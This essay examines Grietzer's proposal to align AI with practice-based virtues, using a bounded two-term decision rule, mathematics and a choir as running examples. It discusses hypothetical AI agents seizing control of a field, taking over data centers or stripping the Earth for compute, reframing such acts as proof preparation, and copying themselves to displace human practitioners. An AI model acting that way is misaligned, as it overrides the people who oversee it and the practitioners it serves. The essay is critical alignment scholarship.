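The restriction to $M$ matters because a mathematician might do more for the field by becoming science minister. There are exceptions even within $M$. For example, Grietzer imagines a billionaire who will give mathematics $100 billion if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand.

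Generative AI could make Grietzer's condition fail in practices that used to meet it. When a chatbot passes on a good answer from a programming forum, the answer is as good as before but brings the forum fewer new contributors. Tao's August paper describes a similar change in mathematics, where solving a problem no longer reliably brings new techniques and trained students. The condition covers ordinary circumstances, so it doesn't determine what an agent should do when circumstances change this much. A sensible agent might put more effort into restoring the lost benefits, for example by writing up a proof so that students can extend it.

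The account also challenges the substitution case, which removes one effect of a practice to see what value is left. Grietzer thinks people usually treat a practice's effects instead as evidence that it belongs to a flourishing whole. Someone who defends research in quantum physics will mention the technology it made possible, without meaning that only the technology matters. By the same reasoning, the fact that choir practice also teaches children to read music would be a reason to value the singing itself. People do seem to argue this way, but mutual support can't be enough to show that a practice has value in itself. Coal mines and railways supported each other for a century, and few people valued coal mining for its own sake.

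### A universe full of Aristotles

An agent that maximizes philosophy needs some way to add philosophy up. If Aristotle or the Indian philosopher Dharmakirti produced the most excellent philosophy so far, Grietzer asks, should we "tile the universe" with separate societies designed to reproduce classical Greek or Indian thought?

Suppose the choice is between one philosophical tradition that lasts 24 centuries and 100 isolated copies of its first two centuries. If every century counts equally, the copies are more valuable, by 200 to 24. If repeated material counts for only 1% as much as new material, they are less valuable, by about 4 to 24. If a tradition's value is the square of its length, the 100 copies are less valuable, by 400 to 576, but 150 copies would be more valuable. Grietzer thinks any answer about which of these rules is right would be arbitrary.

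A philosopher deciding what to write has to compare, at most, different ways the existing tradition could develop. So "aggregate philosophical excellence" means something to a person choosing among philosophical projects, but it loses its meaning when a planner uses it to compare worlds with different numbers of separate traditions.

This is persuasive about tiling the universe, but less persuasive about ordinary administration. A foundation that can pay for either one large philosophy department or three small ones faces a smaller version of the planner's question, which it can't answer by writing excellent philosophy. Grietzer acknowledges that somebody has to divide scarce resources among practices.

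Grietzer also has a more practical objection to maximizing. Citing Liam Kofi Bright's work on scientific fraud, he argues that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably turn to fraud, bribery and slander to promote what they believed. Some of them would be wrong, and a bribe works equally well for a false theory, whereas other scientists can test a paper and ignore it if it fails. When people try to influence science only through good scientific work, the practice filters their mistakes. Grietzer admits that the filter is imperfect, because some kinds of bad work also spread well.

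### A rule with two limits

Grietzer turns the formula into a decision rule. An agent adds a bounded score for how well an act itself meets the standard to a more tightly bounded score for the future excellence it expects the act to bring about:

$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{future excellence} \mid a]\big), \qquad f \le 10,\quad g \le 3$$

The limits of 10 and 3 are only illustrative. Grietzer states the rule for qualities such as kindness, but it is easier to follow in mathematics. His basic version counts only the agent's own future acts, and he suggests that a richer one could add a third term for everyone else's. The second term here covers both.

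| Act | Excellence of the act | Future excellence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good paper | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Slightly weaker paper that teaches others a method | 7.5 | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| Seizing control of the field | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent writes the paper that teaches others, giving up half a point of present excellence for 0.9 points of future excellence. It doesn't seize control of the field, even if it expects to bring about a thousand excellent papers that way, because future excellence can never add more than 3 points. Without that limit, those papers would add a thousand points, and seizing control would be by far the best option.

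The rule is less safe when the agent has nothing good to do. Suppose it is stuck, and the best mathematics it can manage scores 0.5 now and 2 for the future, for a total of 2.5. Seizing control still scores 3, so the agent would choose that. Grietzer's condition is supposed to prevent this. For a quality such as kindness, the condition is that there are almost always very kind acts that also do a lot to promote kindness. This claim about the world is probably least reliable in emergencies, when people most need the agent to behave well.

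A designer could score acts that violate the standard far below zero, so that seizing control would total, say, −10 + 3 = −7. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the agent's safety depend on a list of violations. Grietzer suspects, as many do, that an advanced AI would find ways around plain prohibitions, which is partly why he wants agents to care actively about qualities like honesty.

### Coaches and therapists

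Grietzer's model for most AI that helps people is a *support practice*, a separate activity with its own standards that serves another practice. Coaching, therapy, raising money, maintaining buildings and explaining a field to the public are all support practices. The town's choir might use this kind of help, but it doesn't need an AI system to sing for it. A good couples' therapist is closely involved in a couple's relationship but isn't a party to it. The therapist might help the couple have a difficult conversation, but would fail as a therapist by having it for them.

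Each kind of support has its own ethics. A choir's coach may tell the altos that they are flat, but the person who books the hall should not. Objectives based on empowerment are meant to protect people's influence in general, but a coach also needs to know what good singing is and which parts of achieving it should be left to the singers. An AI coach that corrected every wrong note through an earpiece might improve the concert, but it would be coaching badly, because the singers would no longer be listening to one another.

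Grietzer himself raises the main doubt about this, asking what would stop an AI marriage therapist on Mars from treating its clients well while stripping the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist for them. The standards of therapy mostly concern the couple, so they may not rule this out. On a smaller scale, an excellent AI coach in the choir's town might persuade the council to cut the folk dancers' grant.

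One possible solution is to give the AI a role that has no outsiders. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes human flourishing as a whole as an aim for AI. Grietzer isn't sure that supporting human flourishing in general is a practice in any useful sense, because people understand flourishing through particular practices that go well together. He relies instead on virtues that apply to every activity. In his view, an agent should do whatever it does "carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully, honestly, sensitively". He treats these virtues as practices too, so an honest agent cares about its future honesty but won't lie to protect it.

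This relies heavily on the virtues. Mathematics has proofs, journals and seminars in which people argue about what is good, but kindness has no field of its own, and there may be no kind way to divide a budget between singers and dancers. Grietzer accepts that the agent has to rely more on its own way of deliberating here than in mathematics.

### Whether buying computers is mathematics

The decision rule scores acts, so whoever applies it has to decide where an act begins and ends. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics while picking up a pen, taking the bus to the office or buying amphetamines. For an AI mathematician, the equivalents might be opening a programming tool, searching for new papers and harvesting the Earth for computing power.

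Whether the agent is safe or dangerous could depend on how it divides its behavior into actions. If it treats taking over a data center as a separate action, that action's mathematical excellence is 0 and the agent will avoid it. If it treats the takeover as one step in writing a paper, it might score the whole thing at 8 + 3 = 11 and prefer it to the paper that teaches others.

Grietzer calls these questions complex but not nonsensical. He thinks a practice may be organized enough to separate its own workings from what outsiders provide, and that this boundary will be more stable if a support practice does the providing. Human mathematicians already do something like this when they need a large computer, usually by applying to someone whose job is to share it among many users. A designer could require an AI mathematician to do the same, which seems wise. But this would be an institutional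 requirement, and the idea of good mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

An agent might also rationalize violating the practice's standards. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), a post that proposes virtues as a target for AI alignment, warns that virtues leave a lot of room for reframing. For example, an agent could justify aggression against an opponent as justice because the opponent broke a promise. An AI mathematician could similarly come to describe acquiring almost anything as preparation for a proof.

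### Who sets the standard

Grietzer argues that practitioners work out the standard as they go, by attempting excellent work and seeing what others build on. No individual has the final theory of good mathematics, and a field's present consensus can be mistaken. What excellence ultimately requires depends partly on how the standards develop through these attempts.

This is a fair description of how a field run by people develops, but it is less reassuring if AI does most of the work. Suppose an AI system writes 95% of the papers in a field of mathematics, all of them in good faith. Young mathematicians will learn what good mathematics looks like mainly from those papers, and their judgments will then help set the standard for the system. The system could meet that standard perfectly while the standard moved toward whatever the system did well.

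A practice's internal standards can also be bad. An excellent cockfight probably leads to more excellent cockfights, so cockfighting may well satisfy the material efficacy condition. The condition helps explain how a practice keeps going, but not whether it should continue. Grietzer can object to cockfighting on grounds of kindness, but then someone has to choose the virtues and say what they require.

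*Aligning to Virtues* claims that people agree more about virtues than about most other values. Its commenters reply that people mainly agree about the words, since "honor" has led to killings and "duty" could mean duty to anyone. Asked who would select the virtues, the author suggests a mixture of deferring to the processes that produced existing virtues, letting different people develop different virtues in different AIs, and reasoning about the virtues' properties and consequences. That plan is reasonable for a society with time to experiment, but an AI company training a model this month would still have to make most of the choices.

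### Whether training could produce such an agent

Grietzer published a version of the rule in 2023, in *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*. One commenter called the formula meaningless or tautological, and Grietzer replied that the rule starts from a separate rating of how well each act meets the standard. This answers the charge of circularity, but most of the difficulty is in supplying that rating.

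His more recent essay sets out four conditions for teaching an agent such a value by reinforcement learning, with a language model probably supplying the ratings:

- The quality has to be natural enough that rewarding some examples makes the agent behave similarly in new situations.
- Acting well has to build up resources for acting well later, so that the agent doesn't do better by seeking power first. A young actor could become President of the United States and then get great directors' attention, but good work in a regional theater also leads to better parts.
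- The agent must always be able to become more capable without losing the quality. The most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a nice manager can keep getting better at the job and stay nice.
- The trained model has to provide the basis for a better rating system, by the judgment of human experts, so that the process can repeat.

The fourth condition is the most worrying if the experts' taste is changing along with the model. The second condition may fail in fields where money or political power works better than skill.

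In 2023, Grietzer was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement would produce an agent with this two-part rule, even if a value met his conditions. Many human values seem to have this structure, but he allowed that the reason might be something special about human minds or their surroundings. One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* is more pessimistic and argues that reinforcement learning erodes virtue because it keeps rewarding an agent for giving in to temptation.

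Grietzer does argue that such an agent, once trained, would be more stable than one that pursues a goal. Suppose a government tries to maximize democracy by setting up a secret police force to find and kill its enemies, and increases the force's budget whenever it reports a new plot. The force learns to report plots and may end up running the government. A government that promotes democracy only by democratic means never creates this threat. Similarly, an agent that applies its standard to every part of its own reasoning should be less likely to develop a part that works against it. This is plausible, but it depends on the agent being able to recognize violations in its own workings.

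Grietzer, in *virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, describes a project to test these ideas on language models and turn them into guidelines for training. One of its funders, Gavin Leech, calls it an open question whether current models are capable enough to learn such self-sustaining values. Grietzer says experiments with Joel Lehman are in progress. For now, the case for the proposal rests on analogies with people and institutions.

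### Results that somebody has to want

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, worries about AI that combines virtues with goals. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure in the world and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes fears that the goal would override the virtues because they are "more squishy and slippery", though he adds that the AI's virtues might lead it to notice the pattern and object.

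Grietzer could reply that an AI shouldn't have such goals. When a reader brought up Grietzer's formula, Byrnes doubted that AI could do without such goals. In his experience, people who accomplish difficult things want the result directly. He predicted that whoever solved the Riemann hypothesis would be intensely curious about why it was true, or very eager to become famous.

Six months later, as Hadari and Koberda recount, Levent Alpöge produced a proof with Claude. This suggests that a person can supply the motivation while a model does much of the mathematics, though it doesn't settle the disagreement. The two motives Byrnes describes also differ in a way that supports Grietzer's view. Somebody who wants to know why a theorem is true can find out only by doing or learning mathematics, whereas somebody who wants fame can get it in other ways, including fraud. Curiosity of this kind is therefore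 already close to promoting mathematics mathematically.

A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* argues that results matter, using the example of an AI running the agency that regulates American aviation. People would care whether planes crashed, and an honest and fair AI that didn't think hard about consequences would be a bad choice. Another commenter replies that a superintelligent AI whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Each is right about the agent they describe. Passengers can describe safe flights without mentioning how the regulator works, so an agent needs to care about that result, but it also needs limits on how it achieves it.

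Some researchers require less of AI than Grietzer does. Joe Carlsmith's *How Human Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be* argues that an AI's safety depends mostly on motives to reject harmful actions, and much less on whether it shares people's long-term aims. This leaves more room for error, because an AI mathematician that reliably refused to seize computers would be fairly safe even if it had poor taste in theorems, though it might do nothing for mathematics as a practice.

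The X-AI-Phi Lab at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also wants to base safety on an AI's character. A member of its team says that the difficulties lie in implementation, such as how to collect people's moral intuitions and how much data to use, and that bad behavior by a model would reflect poor training and not a flaw in the overall direction. That may be true of the first failure, but researchers should be able to say how many failures would count against their program. *Aligning to Virtues* is franker about a related problem, conceding that virtues give AIs more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether their training has worked.

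### If the excellent practitioner is an AI

Grietzer allows that AI systems may take part in human practices or have their own. His decision rule doesn't specify who does the excellent work. Suppose an AI mathematician can spend an afternoon either teaching a class of students, which would bring its future term to 2.6, or setting up another copy of itself, which would bring it to 2.9. If both are equally good as mathematical acts, the agent makes the copy. If this choice is repeated many times, mathematics could flourish by its own standards with hardly any people in it.

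When a practice's standard refers to particular people, an agent can't so easily replace them and still meet the standard. If a chatbot took over one side of a friendship, the friendship would be over, even if it wrote every message better than the friend would have. An agent that promoted friendship only in friendly ways would therefore have to leave both people in it. If a choir exists so that neighbors can sing together, excellent synthetic voices don't meet its standard.

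Mathematicians usually judge a theorem without regard to who or what proved it. They could instead treat someone's understanding of a piece of mathematics as part of its excellence, as the medalists' declaration nearly does. An AI that proved theorems nobody read would then score badly. But an AI could still make all the discoveries and leave people to study them, so mathematicians who wanted people to make discoveries would have to reserve some of that work for them. Chess organizers still reserve the major championships for people, although computers have been stronger players for decades.

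There is a good reason to keep human practitioners even if AI is no worse than they are. MacIntyre counts the life a person lives in pursuing a practice as one of its goods, and a person who stops painting loses that life however well a machine paints. If AI systems turn out to have lives that go better when they practice something, that would be a reason to make room for them too, but it would not restore what the painter lost.

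The choir may face a smaller version of this question if its only bass moves away. The singers could have an AI sing the part, which might keep rehearsals going through the winter. A coach who understood what the choir was for would help them set this up and also advertise for a new person to sing bass.
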